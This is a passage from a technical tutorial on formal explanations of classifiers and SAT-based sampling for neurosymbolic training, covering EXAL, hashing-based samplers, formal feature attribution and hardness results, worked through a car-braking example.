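Relevant features are harder to identify. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) studies both problems for several families of classifiers. Finding one explanation that contains a feature is enough to show that the feature is relevant. By the duality theorem, this can be a contrastive explanation, because each feature in a minimal hitting set must be the only member of that set to hit some set in the collection. For decision trees, we can therefore list the contrastive explanations from the leaves and see which features occur in them.

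To show that a feature is irrelevant, we have to rule out every explanation that might contain it. We do this by checking whether any sufficient set stops being sufficient when we remove the feature. Sufficiency must hold for all inputs, so this check is generally harder than what a SAT solver decides in one call. Marques-Silva reports that, for random forests, splitting the check into a series of SAT calls is orders of magnitude faster than encoding it all at once.

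A few well-chosen explanations may still identify all the relevant features. Suppose the first explanation of the majority neuron contains 11 inputs. If the deletion algorithm is run again and tries to remove those 11 first, it keeps the other ten and one of the original 11. Together, the two explanations include all 21 inputs, which shows that every input is relevant without computing the other 352,714 explanations.

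The necessary features also show whether a prediction has more than one abductive explanation. If they are sufficient together, they form the only one, because every abductive explanation contains them and needs nothing else. If they aren't sufficient, there are at least two, because if there were only one, all its features would be necessary. For (0,1,1,0), the only necessary feature is f2, and {f2} is sufficient, so the red light is the only explanation. For (1,1,0,1), no feature is necessary and the empty set is not sufficient, so there are at least two explanations. With binary features, this check takes one classifier run per feature and one solver call.

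## Sampling complete assignments that satisfy a formula

The enumeration loop starts from a scene whose features we know, but we may not know them while the network that detects them is still in training. The log of a test drive might contain a camera image and record that the car braked, but not whether there was a pedestrian or a red light. We then know only that φ was true for that image, and 13 of the 16 complete assignments satisfy φ.

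### Training a network from a formula

Neural probabilistic logic is a way to learn from such logs. The network outputs a probability for each binary variable. Suppose that for one image it gives 0.1 for a pedestrian, 0.8 for a red light, and 0.5 each for driving slowly and for a crosswalk. If we treat the four variables as independent, the probability of a complete assignment is a product. For (0,1,1,0) it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18. The probability of the formula is then

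P(φ | x) = the sum of P(f | x) over all complete assignments f that satisfy φ.

This sum is a weighted model count. In the car example, we can compute it more easily by subtracting the probability that the car fails to brake, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.135, from 1, which gives P(φ | x) = 0.865.

Training raises this probability for images where the car braked, and raises the probability of the negation, ¬f1 ∧ ¬f2 ∧ (f3 ∨ ¬f4), for the other images. The usual loss is −log P(φ | x), or 0.145 in this example. Computing the sum exactly is in general at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any formula. Some systems translate the formula into a circuit on which the sum is quick to compute, but *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula.

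Verreet and colleagues instead draw a limited number of satisfying assignments and train the network on them. In their method, EXAL, the EXPLAIN step draws the assignments (which they call explanations), AGREE weights them, and LEARN updates the network. The gradient passes only through the network, so the logical part can be any program that finds satisfying assignments.

### Random choices and forced values

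EXPLAIN is a randomized version of DPLL, a search procedure from the 1960s that modern SAT solvers build on. It takes a formula in clauses and starts with every variable open:

1. Set every variable whose value a clause forces. If all literals of a clause but one are false, the last one has to be true.
2. If the assignment is complete and satisfies the formula, return it.
3. If some clause can no longer be true, start again with every variable open.
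4. Otherwise pick an open variable and a value for it at random, and go back to step 1.

The braking formula has two clauses:

(f1 ∨ f2 ∨ ¬f3) ∧ (f1 ∨ f2 ∨ f4)

Suppose the algorithm always picks the variables in the order f1 to f4 and flips a fair coin for each value.

| Coin flips | Forced values | Assignments reached | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 = 1, then f2, f3 and f4 | none | 8 | 1/16 |
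| f1 = 0, f2 = 1, then f3 and f4 | none | 4 | 1/16 |
| f1 = 0, f2 = 0 | f3 = 0, f4 = 1 | only (0,0,0,1) | 1/4 |

A uniform sampler would return each of the 13 assignments with probability 1/13, or about 0.077. This version returns (0,0,0,1), the scene in which the car brakes only because it is too fast near a crosswalk, more than three times as often. Each coin flip halves an assignment's probability, and forced values need no flip, so the algorithm returns assignments with more forced values more often.

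The published version of EXPLAIN also picks the variable at random, which reduces the bias. The probability of (0,0,0,1) falls to 11/96, or about 0.115, which is still about 1.5 times its probability under uniform sampling.

How the algorithm handles conflicts also affects the sampling probabilities. The braking formula never produces a conflict, but (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) can, again with the variables in order. If a and b are both 0, one clause forces c = 1 and the other forces c = 0. If the algorithm then restarts, each of the six satisfying assignments has probability 1/6, but a quarter of the attempts are discarded. If it instead backtracks to the latest choice and tries b = 1, it discards no attempts, but the two assignments with a = 0 and b = 1 have probability 1/4 each and the other four 1/8 each. The pseudocode of Verreet and colleagues restarts, while their implementation backtracks.

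Weighting each coin by the number of satisfying assignments that have each value removes the bias. Of the 13 satisfying assignments, eight have f1 = 1, so we choose f1 = 1 with probability 8/13. Of the five with f1 = 0, four have f2 = 1, so if f1 = 0 we choose f2 = 1 with probability 4/5. Then (0,0,0,1) has probability 5/13 × 1/5 = 1/13, the same as every other satisfying assignment. Smarch, one of the samplers in *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025), works this way, but it has to count satisfying assignments at every step.

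### Samplers that guarantee near-uniformity

A simpler way to sample uniformly is to list all satisfying assignments and pick one at random. This works when there are 13 assignments, but *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (Meel, 2014) reports formulas from hardware testing with around 2¹⁰⁰. Hashing-based samplers avoid listing them all by randomly dividing the set into small pieces and listing the assignments in only one piece.

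We use random parity constraints to divide the set of satisfying assignments. For each constraint, we include each variable with probability 1/2 and require the number of included variables with value 1 to be odd or even, also chosen at random. As *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) explains, each assignment meets such a constraint with probability 1/2, independently for any two different assignments. One constraint therefore cuts the set roughly in half, whatever the formula.

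For the car, suppose the constraints are that exactly one of f1 and f3 is 1 and exactly one of f2 and f4 is 1. The first constraint leaves six of the 13 satisfying assignments, and both together leave three: (1,1,0,0), (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,1,0). Each pair can contain an odd or even number of 1s, and the four possible combinations divide the 13 assignments into cells of three, three, four and three. To draw a sample, we choose a cell at random, have the solver list every assignment in it, and pick one. It no longer matters which assignments the solver tends to find first, because it has to find all those in the cell.

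The same cells give an approximate count. If one of four cells contains three assignments, the estimated total is 12, close to the true count of 13. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduces ApproxMC, a tool built on this idea. ApproxMC adds parity constraints until a random cell contains between one assignment and a fixed maximum, then multiplies the size of the cell by the number of cells. It repeats this many times and returns the median. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the result lies within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the paper's formulas allow up to 54 assignments per cell and require 172 repetitions.

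The approximate counter in the Anchors experiment solved counting problems of this kind. In practice, the estimates are much more accurate than the guarantee requires. Meel, Vardi and colleagues (2015), in *Constrained Sampling and Counting*, found that ApproxMC came within 4% of the exact count on the formulas where they could check it, with the tolerance set to 75%. It also handled formulas with more than 400,000 variables, while the exact counter Cachet reached about 13,000 within a 20-hour limit.

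Their sampler, UniGen, first calls ApproxMC to decide how many parity constraints to add. If there are N satisfying assignments, each one comes up with a probability between

1 / ((1 + ε)N) and (1 + ε) / N.

The fixed-order version of EXPLAIN would need ε = 2.25 to meet this condition on the braking formula. Meel and colleagues also used UniGen to draw four million samples from a formula with about 16,000 satisfying assignments, and could not statistically distinguish the results from truly uniform sampling.

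Solvers handle long parity constraints poorly, and each constraint contains about half of the variables. Building the constraints only from variables that determine all the others makes them shorter. In the two-neuron braking network, f1 to f4 determine h and y, so the constraints can leave out h and y. Meel and colleagues report that restricting the constraints in this way made UniGen2 and ApproxMC 100 to 1,000 times faster without weakening the guarantees. Meel's 2017 thesis, *Constrained Counting and Sampling*, gives a limit of about a million variables.

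Both kinds of tool are still in active development. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) lists seven versions of ApproxMC. The latest is faster than its predecessor, but its guarantee holds only for tolerances above 1, so the count may be off by more than a factor of two. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) reports that entrants combined ApproxMC with exact counters and switched to the next counter when one ran out of time. For sampling, *DEMOTIC* (2025) lists UniGen3 as the tool with a uniformity guarantee, and CMSGen and QuickSampler as tools designed mainly for speed.

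The newest fast sampler closely resembles EXPLAIN. Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026), in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation*, run thousands of searches in parallel on a graphics processor. Each search sets some variables at random, applies the forced values, and stops if it reaches a conflict. On digital circuits, their sampler was 83 to 1,571 times faster than CMSGen, depending on the group of circuits. It has no formal guarantee of uniformity, so they checked it with Barbarik, a statistical test that should accept samplers close to uniform and reject those far from it. The sampler passed on all 65 circuit problems tested.

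I would not conclude from this that random choices with forced values are harmless in general. Barbarik may accept or reject a sampler that is between "close" and "far". The 65 problems were also only those, out of 92, on which the test finished and accepted a sampler known to be uniform. In a circuit, the inputs determine all the other values, and the sampler sets the inputs first. It is also easy to write formulas, such as the one for the car, on which the same procedure gives visibly skewed samples.

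### Drawing fewer repeats

Verreet and colleagues aim to get many distinct assignments from a given number of draws, not to sample uniformly. They define the diversity of a set of samples as the number of distinct satisfying assignments in it, regardless of how much those assignments differ. For example, (1,1,1,1) and (1,1,1,0) count as two, and so do (0,1,1,0) and (1,0,0,1), although the first pair differs in one value and the second in all four.

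They describe diversity as a stronger criterion than uniformity, but I think the two are just different. A sampler that returned the same 600 distinct assignments in every batch would have perfect diversity for batches of 600, but would be useless for estimating how often a red light occurs among all satisfying assignments. A uniform sampler can estimate that frequency but wastes draws on repeats. Thirteen uniform draws from the car's 13 assignments yield 8.4 distinct ones on average, and the fixed-order version of EXPLAIN yields 7.8.

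A simple remedy is to make each choice less likely every time the algorithm makes it. If EXPLAIN has already extended a partial assignment in a certain way N times, it gives that extension a weight of

exp(−Nθ),

where θ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With θ = 0, nothing changes. With exp(−θ) = 0.1, a first run that chose f1 = 1 lowers the weight of that choice from 1 to 0.1, so the next run chooses it with probability 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. A very strong penalty makes the algorithm alternate at every branch, and 13 draws then give 10 or 11 distinct assignments. It still falls short of 13 because it visits the branch with f1 = 0 and f2 = 0 as often as its neighbour with f2 = 1, even though the former contains one assignment and the latter four.

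Verreet and colleagues also propose to learn θ with a generative flow network. This is a method for training a step-by-step process so that it ends in each possible final state with a probability proportional to a reward. Here a state consists of the current partial assignment, the number of the run, and the set of assignments found so far. The reward at the end of the last run is the number of distinct satisfying assignments in that set. We can picture the method as water flowing from the initial state through a network of pipes. In every state, the water that comes in must equal the water that goes on plus the reward that drains away there:

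inflow(s) = reward(s) + outflow(s)

If the process chooses each step with probability proportional to the flow through it, it reaches each final state with probability proportional to that state's reward. Training reduces the mismatch between the two sides of this equation, and θ is then set to imitate the resulting process as closely as possible.

Sampling in proportion to a reward does not maximize it, although the paper presents the method as maximizing diversity. With 13 runs on the braking formula, any non-empty set of the 13 satisfying assignments is a possible outcome, and far more of these sets are medium-sized than large. If each set comes up in proportion to its size, the average size is 7, which is worse than the 8.4 from uniform sampling. With three runs, sampling in proportion to size does better, averaging 2.82 against 2.78 for uniform sampling. The method should therefore work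 best when there are few runs compared with satisfying assignments, which is the usual case in training.

### Weighting the samples

Some of the sampled assignments fit the image better than others, and the only evidence about this is the network's own output. With the outputs (0.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5), the assignment (0,1,1,0) has probability 0.18 and (1,0,0,1) has 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. AGREE turns these into weights that add up to 1:

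0.18 / 0.185 ≈ 0.973 and 0.005 / 0.185 ≈ 0.027.

These are the best possible weights for the objective that the method minimizes. Let Ψ be the set of distinct samples, P(f) the network's probability for f, and Q(f) any choice of weights on Ψ that add up to 1. The objective is

L = Σ Q(f) log (Q(f) / P(f)).

Write P(Ψ) for the sum of P(f) over the samples, and Q\*(f) = P(f) / P(Ψ) for the weights that AGREE uses. Since P(f) = Q\*(f) P(Ψ), we can split the objective into two parts:

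L = Σ Q(f) log (Q(f) / Q\*(f)) − log P(Ψ).

The sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if Q = Q\*. The other part of L doesn't depend on the weights, so L is smallest when Q = Q\*, where it equals −log P(Ψ). In the example, equal weights give L = 2.81 and the AGREE weights give L = 1.69. The true loss is 0.145.

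The remaining difference comes from the satisfying assignments we did not sample. P(Ψ) leaves out their probabilities, so its value of 0.185 is a lower bound on P(φ | x), which is 0.865. Samples of the negation give an upper bound in the same way. Each of the three scenes without braking has probability 0.045, so drawing one of them lowers the upper bound to 0.955, and drawing all three lowers it to exactly 0.865.

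Repeats are worth avoiding because a second copy of (0,1,1,0) adds nothing to the sum, while (0,1,0,1) adds 0.18 and raises the lower bound to 0.365. A new satisfying assignment can never loosen the bound, but the number of distinct samples doesn't determine how tight it is. The four scenes with a pedestrian and no red light have a total probability of only 0.02, compared with 0.18 for (0,1,1,0) alone.

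Which assignments the sampler returns matters more as the network becomes more confident. If the network were 99% sure of each value in (0,1,1,0), that assignment would have a probability of 0.96, but a uniform sampler would still return it only once in 13 draws on average. Some versions of the hashing-based samplers weight assignments by their probability, but Meel and colleagues note that these work well only if the largest weight is not too many times the smallest. Here the ratio would be 99⁴, or about 96 million.

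LEARN then trains the network as if someone had labelled the image. The label for each variable is its weighted average over the samples.

| Variable | Two samples, equal weights | Two samples, AGREE weights | All 13 assignments, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.116 |
| f2, red light | 0.5 | 0.973 | 0.925 |
| f3, driving slowly | 0.5 | 0.973 | 0.474 |
| f4, crosswalk | 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.526 |

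Without AGREE, the network learns nothing from these two samples. With it, the labels for the pedestrian and the red light are close to the exact ones in the last column. The labels for speed and crosswalk are far from the exact ones, because the only likely sample happens to have a slow car and no crosswalk. The method draws new samples in every training step, so some of these errors should cancel out over time, and drawing more samples per step makes them smaller.

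Verreet and colleagues call their objective an unbiased approximation of the likelihood, but their own lower bound contradicts this, since an estimate that can be too low but never too high is too low on average. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, find that existing biased approximations have trouble training a network even on problems small enough to solve exactly. They propose an unbiased estimate of the gradient that needs only a logarithmic number of SAT calls under mild assumptions.

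### The 2024 experiments

Verreet and colleagues first counted distinct samples on nine artificial formulas with 15 to 60 variables, averaging over 200 runs for each. Without a penalty, EXPLAIN came close to a uniform sampler on many of them. It did worse on formulas that define new variables from earlier ones, such as f4 ⇔ f1 ∧ (f2 ∨ f3), probably because of the forced-value bias. Three of the eight satisfying assignments of that formula have f4 = 1, but if the algorithm picks f4 first and flips a coin, those three together get half the probability. A penalty increased the number of distinct samples, sometimes almost to the maximum, though very large values of θ could make the sampler unstable. The learned θ also did better than uniform sampling.

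Another test used three 24-variable formulas, each true for exactly half of all complete assignments, and random probabilities in place of a network's output. The estimates approached the true probability only with the AGREE weights, and faster with the penalty.

The main benchmark was MNIST addition, in which the network receives images of the digits of two numbers and learns only from their sum. For two 15-digit numbers, there are 10³⁰ ways to label the images, and up to 10¹⁵ of them give the right sum. EXAL drew 600 samples per training step. Its main competitor was A-NeSI, which trains a second network to imitate the logical part.

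| | 2 digits per number | 4 digits | 15 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, EXAL | 95.8% | 91.8% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, A-NeSI | 96.0% | 92.6% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy, DeepStochLog (exact) | 96.4% | 92.7% | timed out |
| Training time, EXAL | 51 min | 75 min | 199 min |
| Training time, A-NeSI | 82 min | 198 min | 1,980 min |

An accuracy of 73% for the longest numbers is a strong result because all 30 digits have to be right. A classifier with 99% accuracy per digit would get all 30 right 74% of the time. EXAL was up to ten times faster than A-NeSI but slightly less accurate at every length, by margins not much larger than the variation between runs. Both methods ran on the same hardware, so their times are comparable. But the experiment used a parallel version of EXPLAIN written for digits, so the general algorithm might be slower.

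In the other benchmark, the network takes a map from the game Warcraft as input and has to learn the cost of crossing each square. The only label is the cheapest path between two corners. A satisfying assignment is any set of costs that makes this path the cheapest. Verreet and colleagues sampled these assignments without EXPLAIN. They started from a map with low costs on the path and high costs elsewhere, then repeatedly resampled the costs of squares while keeping the same path the cheapest.

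| | 12 × 12 map | 30 × 30 map |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, EXAL | 94.2% ± 1.7 | 80.9% ± 3.8 |
| Accuracy, A-NeSI | 94.6% ± 2.3 | 17.1% ± 16.3 |
| Accuracy, A-NeSI with RLOO | 99.0% ± 1.3 | 67.6% ± 36.8 |
| Training time, EXAL | 11 min | 84 min |
| Training time, A-NeSI | 1,380 min | 2,640 min |

RLOO estimates gradients from samples. The times in this table come from different machines, and EXAL ran on a laptop. I doubt that hardware alone explains a factor of 124 on the smaller map, but the exact ratio means little. The paper also claims a significant lead in accuracy on the larger map. EXAL was more consistent there, but A-NeSI with RLOO varied so much between runs that a 13-point difference in average accuracy is weak evidence.

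### Later methods

Marra and colleagues still list EXAL among the current approximate methods in 2026, but several newer methods address the same problem. In *EM-NeSy*, Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) use as labels the probability of each variable given that φ is true, shown in the last column of the table with the four variables. They prove that training on these labels gives the same gradient as training on −log P(φ | x) directly. Any program that computes or approximates these probabilities can supply the labels, and the network can take several training steps before the labels are recomputed.

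They discuss rejection sampling, which draws complete assignments from the network's output and keeps those that satisfy the formula. It would keep 86.5% of the draws for the car. For the sum of two 15-digit numbers, it would need at least 10¹⁵ draws on average to get one satisfying assignment if the network still predicts every digit at random. EXPLAIN has an advantage in such cases because it uses the formula to construct a satisfying assignment.

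*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) also builds on DPLL, but it searches the branches systematically instead of sampling. It stops exploring a branch as soon as the values so far decide the formula. For the car, f1 = 1 already makes the formula true, so the whole branch contributes 0.1. The branch with f1 = 0 and f2 = 1 contributes 0.72. These two branches give a lower bound of 0.82, compared with the 0.185 EXAL got from two complete assignments. An approximate version stops early and returns bounds that are certain to contain the exact probability. The advantage depends on partial assignments that decide the formula early. For a sum of two numbers, almost every digit matters, so a simple search would need additional tricks.

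*DeepProofLog* (2025) reports better accuracy and scaling on MNIST addition than advanced approximate systems, and better scaling than the exact DeepStochLog. EXAL's speed advantage in 2024 was over the systems available then.

### Hard formulas and wrong accounts

Finding even one satisfying assignment is NP-hard, and EXPLAIN can't avoid this. If random choices nearly always lead to a conflict, it spends its time restarting or backtracking. Modern SAT solvers do better because they derive a new clause from each conflict, which prevents the same conflict from recurring. For example, the parallel sampler of Nadel and colleagues, which doesn't learn from conflicts, was slower than CMSGen, which does, on five problems where at most 0.41% of the parallel sampler's searches succeeded.

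Having many satisfying assignments can also be a problem. For the Warcraft maps, the samples almost never include the true costs, but similar maps are good enough for training. Verreet and colleagues acknowledge that EXAL will do poorly if there are very many satisfying assignments and only one provides a useful signal.

A more basic problem is that an assignment can satisfy the formula and still misdescribe the image. The braking formula stays the same if we swap f1 and f2, so a network that labels every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian gets exactly the same loss as a correct one on every image. More samples, better weights or exact computation would not help, because nothing in the formula distinguishes the two networks. AGREE can even entrench the mistake, since it gives more weight to whatever the network already predicts.

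Such solutions are known as reasoning shortcuts. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that learns to treat pedestrians as red lights, since it has to stop for both. The error goes unnoticed until someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian. In another example, the network sees three digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by calling every digit 0. Labels for some of the individual variables would rule out many shortcuts, but learning from formulas was appealing because it didn't require such labels.

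Sampled assignments also don't show how a trained network reached its output. EXPLAIN takes only the formula as input, so it would draw from the same 13 assignments for every image in which the car brakes. AGREE also uses the network's probabilities, but not the reasons for them. Marra and colleagues similarly point out that tracing a prediction through the rules is faithful to the logical part of the system but leaves the neural part unexplained.

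## Sampling minimal explanations and estimating feature importance

We need to sample abductive explanations of a single known input to learn which of its features made the car brake, because a sampled scene doesn't show this. We may also have to rely on samples when a prediction has too many explanations to list. The obvious way to sample them is to run the deletion algorithm repeatedly, with the features in a new random order each time.

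### Deleting features in a random order

The scene (1,1,0,1) has three abductive explanations, {f1}, {f2} and {f3, f4}, so a uniform sampler would return each with probability 1/3. The deletion algorithm returns {f3, f4} only if it tests both f1 and f2 before f3 and f4, because testing f3 or f4 while f1 or f2 is still fixed permanently removes the tested feature. Four of the 24 orders put f1 and f2 first, so {f3, f4} has probability 4/24 = 1/6. The other two explanations share the remaining 5/6 equally, so each has probability 5/12.

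When explanations don't overlap, the algorithm is more likely to return shorter ones. It eliminates an explanation the first time it tests one of that explanation's features, unless no other explanation remains. It therefore returns the explanation whose first tested feature comes latest, and a longer explanation is more likely to have a feature tested early. For example, if a prediction has two explanations, one with a single feature and one with nine others, the algorithm returns the longer one only if it tests the single feature before the other nine, which has probability 1/10.

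When explanations overlap, the bias can go the other way. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if feature a and at least one of nine others hold, or if x, y and z all hold. When every feature is 1, there are nine explanations with two features and one with three, {x, y, z}. The algorithm returns {x, y, z} whenever it tests a before x, y and z, which happens in at least a quarter of all runs. Each of the nine shorter explanations therefore has a probability of at most 1/12. For the majority neuron with 21 inputs, testing features in random order samples the explanations exactly uniformly, by symmetry. So the size and direction of the bias depend on how the explanations overlap, which we usually don't know.

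We can remove the bias by discarding many of the runs. We first keep a run only if the features of the returned explanation came last in the order. For an explanation with k of the n features, this happens with probability 1/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. This probability doesn't depend on the other explanations, so we can then make all explanations equally likely by randomly discarding some of the remaining runs. For the car, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/6. Keeping {f1} and {f2} only two times out of three makes all three equal to 1/6, and half of all runs are discarded. With 20 features and ten explanations, the same method would keep about one run in 18,500.

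### Formal feature attribution

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, turn the list of explanations into one score per feature. The formal feature attribution (FFA) of feature i is

ffa(i) = (number of abductive explanations that contain i) / (number of abductive explanations).

A feature scores 0 if it is irrelevant and 1 if it is necessary. In one example, three small decision trees together predict that a person earns less than $50,000. The prediction has two explanations, {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}. Education scores 1, working hours and marital status each score 0.5, and every other feature scores 0. LIME and SHAP both give some weight to the person's family relationship, which appears in neither explanation, and neither tool ranks education first.

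For the car, each feature occurs in one of the three explanations, so all four score 1/3. Estimates from random-order deletion instead approach 5/12 for the pedestrian and the red light (f1 and f2) and 1/6 for the speed and the crosswalk (f3 and f4). The first two scores are a quarter too high and the other two are half what they should be, so the pedestrian and the red light seem two and a half times as important as the speed and the crosswalk. The Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all features, gives a total error of 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. Taking more samples reduces the random variation in the estimates but does not remove this error.

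Even exact scores don't show how the features work together. For example, the four scores of 1/3 don't show that a pedestrian is enough to make the car brake, but a crosswalk is enough only when the car is not driving slowly.

### Should every explanation count equally?

Yu and colleagues object to their own definition because a feature that occurs in many explanations of length two should arguably score higher than one that occurs in equally many of length ten. A finite automaton from Cuartas Granada and colleagues illustrates the problem. It reads a path through a maze as a string of moves and rejects the path if it hits a wall or misses the exit. One rejected path of 13 moves has eight abductive explanations. Move 11 occurs in five of them, always with another move, and scores 0.625. Move 13 is an explanation by itself, because every 13-move path that ends with the same move is rejected,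 yet it scores 0.125, the lowest score of any relevant move.

Weighted FFA divides each explanation's vote equally among its features:

wffa(i) = (sum of 1/|X| over all explanations X that contain i) / (number of explanations).

This halves the scores of f3 and f4 in the car example. In the maze, it lowers move 11 to 0.3125 and leaves move 13 at 0.125, so move 13 still ranks well below move 11 even though it suffices alone. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues found that FFA and the weighted version were almost identical after rescaling.

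Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, independently derived the same two scores from the study of voting power. In a committee, a minimal winning coalition is a group that can pass a motion but would fail if any member left. If we treat features as members, the abductive explanations are the minimal winning coalitions. The Holler–Packel index counts the coalitions that include a member. The Deegan–Packel index splits one point equally among the members of each coalition and adds up each member's shares. These indices are the same as FFA and weighted FFA, apart from the division by the number of explanations. A third score, the responsibility index, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

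| | FFA | Limit of random-order sampling | Weighted FFA | Responsibility index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 and f2, each | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 | 1 |
| f3 and f4, each | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Biradar and colleagues motivate their work with a loan rule of the same form as the braking rule. It approves applicants over 20 who want the money for education, and anyone with a high enough credit score or bank balance. They argue that credit score is more relevant than age because it is enough on its own. Plain counting doesn't reflect this difference because it gives both features the same importance.

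They then ask which score follows from reasonable conditions. Both counting indices meet three of these conditions. A feature that occurs in no explanation scores 0, renumbering the features doesn't change their scores, and a feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it and can't fall when it gains more of them. Among the scores that meet all three, only the Holler–Packel index adds up to the combined length of all explanations, and only the Deegan–Packel index adds up to the number of explanations. The choice between the two therefore depends on what the total should be, and a passenger or loan applicant has little reason to prefer either total.

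No scoring method can meet all three conditions and always give scores that add up to 1. In the scene (1,0,1,1), {f1} is the only explanation, so f1 would have to score 1. In (1,1,0,1), f1 appears in the same explanations as before, so it would score 1 again. By the same reasoning, f2 would also score 1, and the total would be at least 2. FFA breaks the third condition because of its division, which gives f1 a score of 1 in the first scene and 1/3 in the second. The division doesn't change how features rank within a single prediction.

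Counting has a more serious problem when an explanation has many variants. Suppose a rule returns 1 if b holds, or if a holds together with any one of ten other features, and every feature is 1. Then a scores 10/11 and b scores 1/11, although b suffices and a doesn't. Excluding impossible inputs can make this worse. Cooper and Amgoud's classifier has 21 features and returns the value of the last one, but doing so produced 184,756 redundant explanations. Under FFA, the last feature would score 1/184,757 and each of the others about 1/2. The responsibility index avoids this because it considers only the smallest explanation containing each feature, so the last feature scores 1 and the others 1/10.

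Biradar and colleagues tested all three indices on classifiers that Slack and colleagues designed in 2020 to deceive LIME and SHAP. Such a classifier decides by race or gender alone when an input looks like a real person, but uses harmless features when it looks like an artificial sample these tools generate. On data about criminal defendants, LIME never ranked race among the top three features when the classifier used two harmless features. Both counting indices ranked race first for 84.5% of the people, and the responsibility index did so for 92.1%. In the attack on SHAP, race came first for 41.6% with SHAP, 86.7% with the counting indices and 94.6% with responsibility. The responsibility index also produced many ties, and in the LIME attack it ranked each of the harmless features first for about 60% of the people, compared with 16% for the counting indices. The experiment shows that abductive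 explanations resist this attack, but it gives little reason to prefer one index over the others.

### Why exact scores are hard to compute

Contrastive explanations are often short, but Yu and colleagues prove in a follow-up paper that deriving the FFA scores from a full list of them is hard, even if each has exactly two features. In that case, we can draw each feature as a point (a vertex) and each contrastive explanation as a line between two points (an edge). By the duality theorem, an abductive explanation is then a minimal vertex cover, which is a set that contains at least one end of every edge and no unnecessary vertices. For example, three vertices in a row, u–v–w, have two minimal vertex covers, {v} and {u, w}.

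Every graph can arise in this way. The classifier returns 1 when each edge has at least one end with value 1, and the input has all features set to 1. A threshold network can compute this rule with one hidden neuron per edge, so the difficulty applies to neural networks too.

Counting minimal vertex covers is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. The remaining step is to show that a method for computing FFA could also be used to count covers. The published proof builds a new graph from two copies of the original but miscounts the new graph's covers. For example, if the original graph is u–v–w and u is the chosen vertex, the proof's formula gives 2 minimal covers containing the first copy of u, but there are 4.

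The theorem is still true, and a simpler construction proves it. Take a graph with N minimal vertex covers and add a vertex a, joined to all the others. A cover without a has to contain every other vertex, so there is only one. A minimal cover with a consists of a and a minimal cover of the original graph, so there are N. Therefore

ffa(a) = N / (N + 1), and N = ffa(a) / (1 − ffa(a)).

An exact FFA score for this one vertex would reveal the count.

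### Why uniform sampling is hard too

Some #P-complete counts are easy to approximate, so this proof leaves open whether we could estimate FFA from a fair sample. A result in *Approximately counting maximal independent set is equivalent to #SAT* (Zhang and Su, 2024) settles this question. An independent set contains no two vertices joined by an edge, and it is maximal if adding any other vertex would break this rule. The vertices outside a minimal vertex cover form a maximal independent set, and vice versa, so a graph has the same number of each.

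Their proof starts from a graph with n vertices and m edges. It replaces each edge with t = n + 2 copies of a five-vertex gadget and attaches one extra vertex to each original vertex. If a selection of original vertices includes both ends of an edge, each copy of the gadget on that edge can be completed in only one way. Otherwise it can be completed in two. A selection that is an independent set of the original graph therefore extends to 2^(tm) maximal independent sets of the new graph, and any other selection extends to at most 2^(t(m−1)). There are at most 2ⁿ of these other selections, so together they add no more than 2^(n−t) = 1/4 of what a single independent set adds. Dividing the number of maximal independent sets in the new graph by 2^(tm) and rounding down therefore gives the number of independent sets in the original graph. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that number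 to any desired accuracy in all graphs unless NP = RP, which would mean that all NP problems have fast randomized algorithms, and few researchers expect this.

Zhang and Su discuss only counting, but their construction also applies to sampling. If we draw a maximal independent set of the new graph uniformly and keep only the original vertices, then at least 80% of the time the result is an independent set of the original graph, and each of these sets is equally likely. The share of them that omit a given vertex is the fraction of the count that remains when we delete that vertex. Repeating this vertex by vertex gives an approximate count. A fast, nearly uniform sampler for abductive explanations would therefore let us approximate the hard count quickly, so no such sampler can exist for all classifiers unless NP = RP, even if we already have the full list of contrastive explanations.

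A vertex's FFA score is also the share of maximal independent sets that omit it. The argument therefore rules out a fast method that always estimates FFA to within a small fraction of 1/n, provided there are enough copies of the gadget to make the unwanted selections negligible.

These are worst-case results, and a SAT solver may still do well on many predictions. With a complete list of contrastive explanations, we can write a formula whose satisfying assignments correspond exactly to the abductive explanations. The formula requires that every contrastive explanation contain at least one chosen feature, and that each chosen feature be the only one chosen in some contrastive explanation. A hashing-based sampler such as UniGen could then sample the satisfying assignments almost uniformly. But the complete list is difficult to get and can be exponentially long.

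### Starting in one direction and switching

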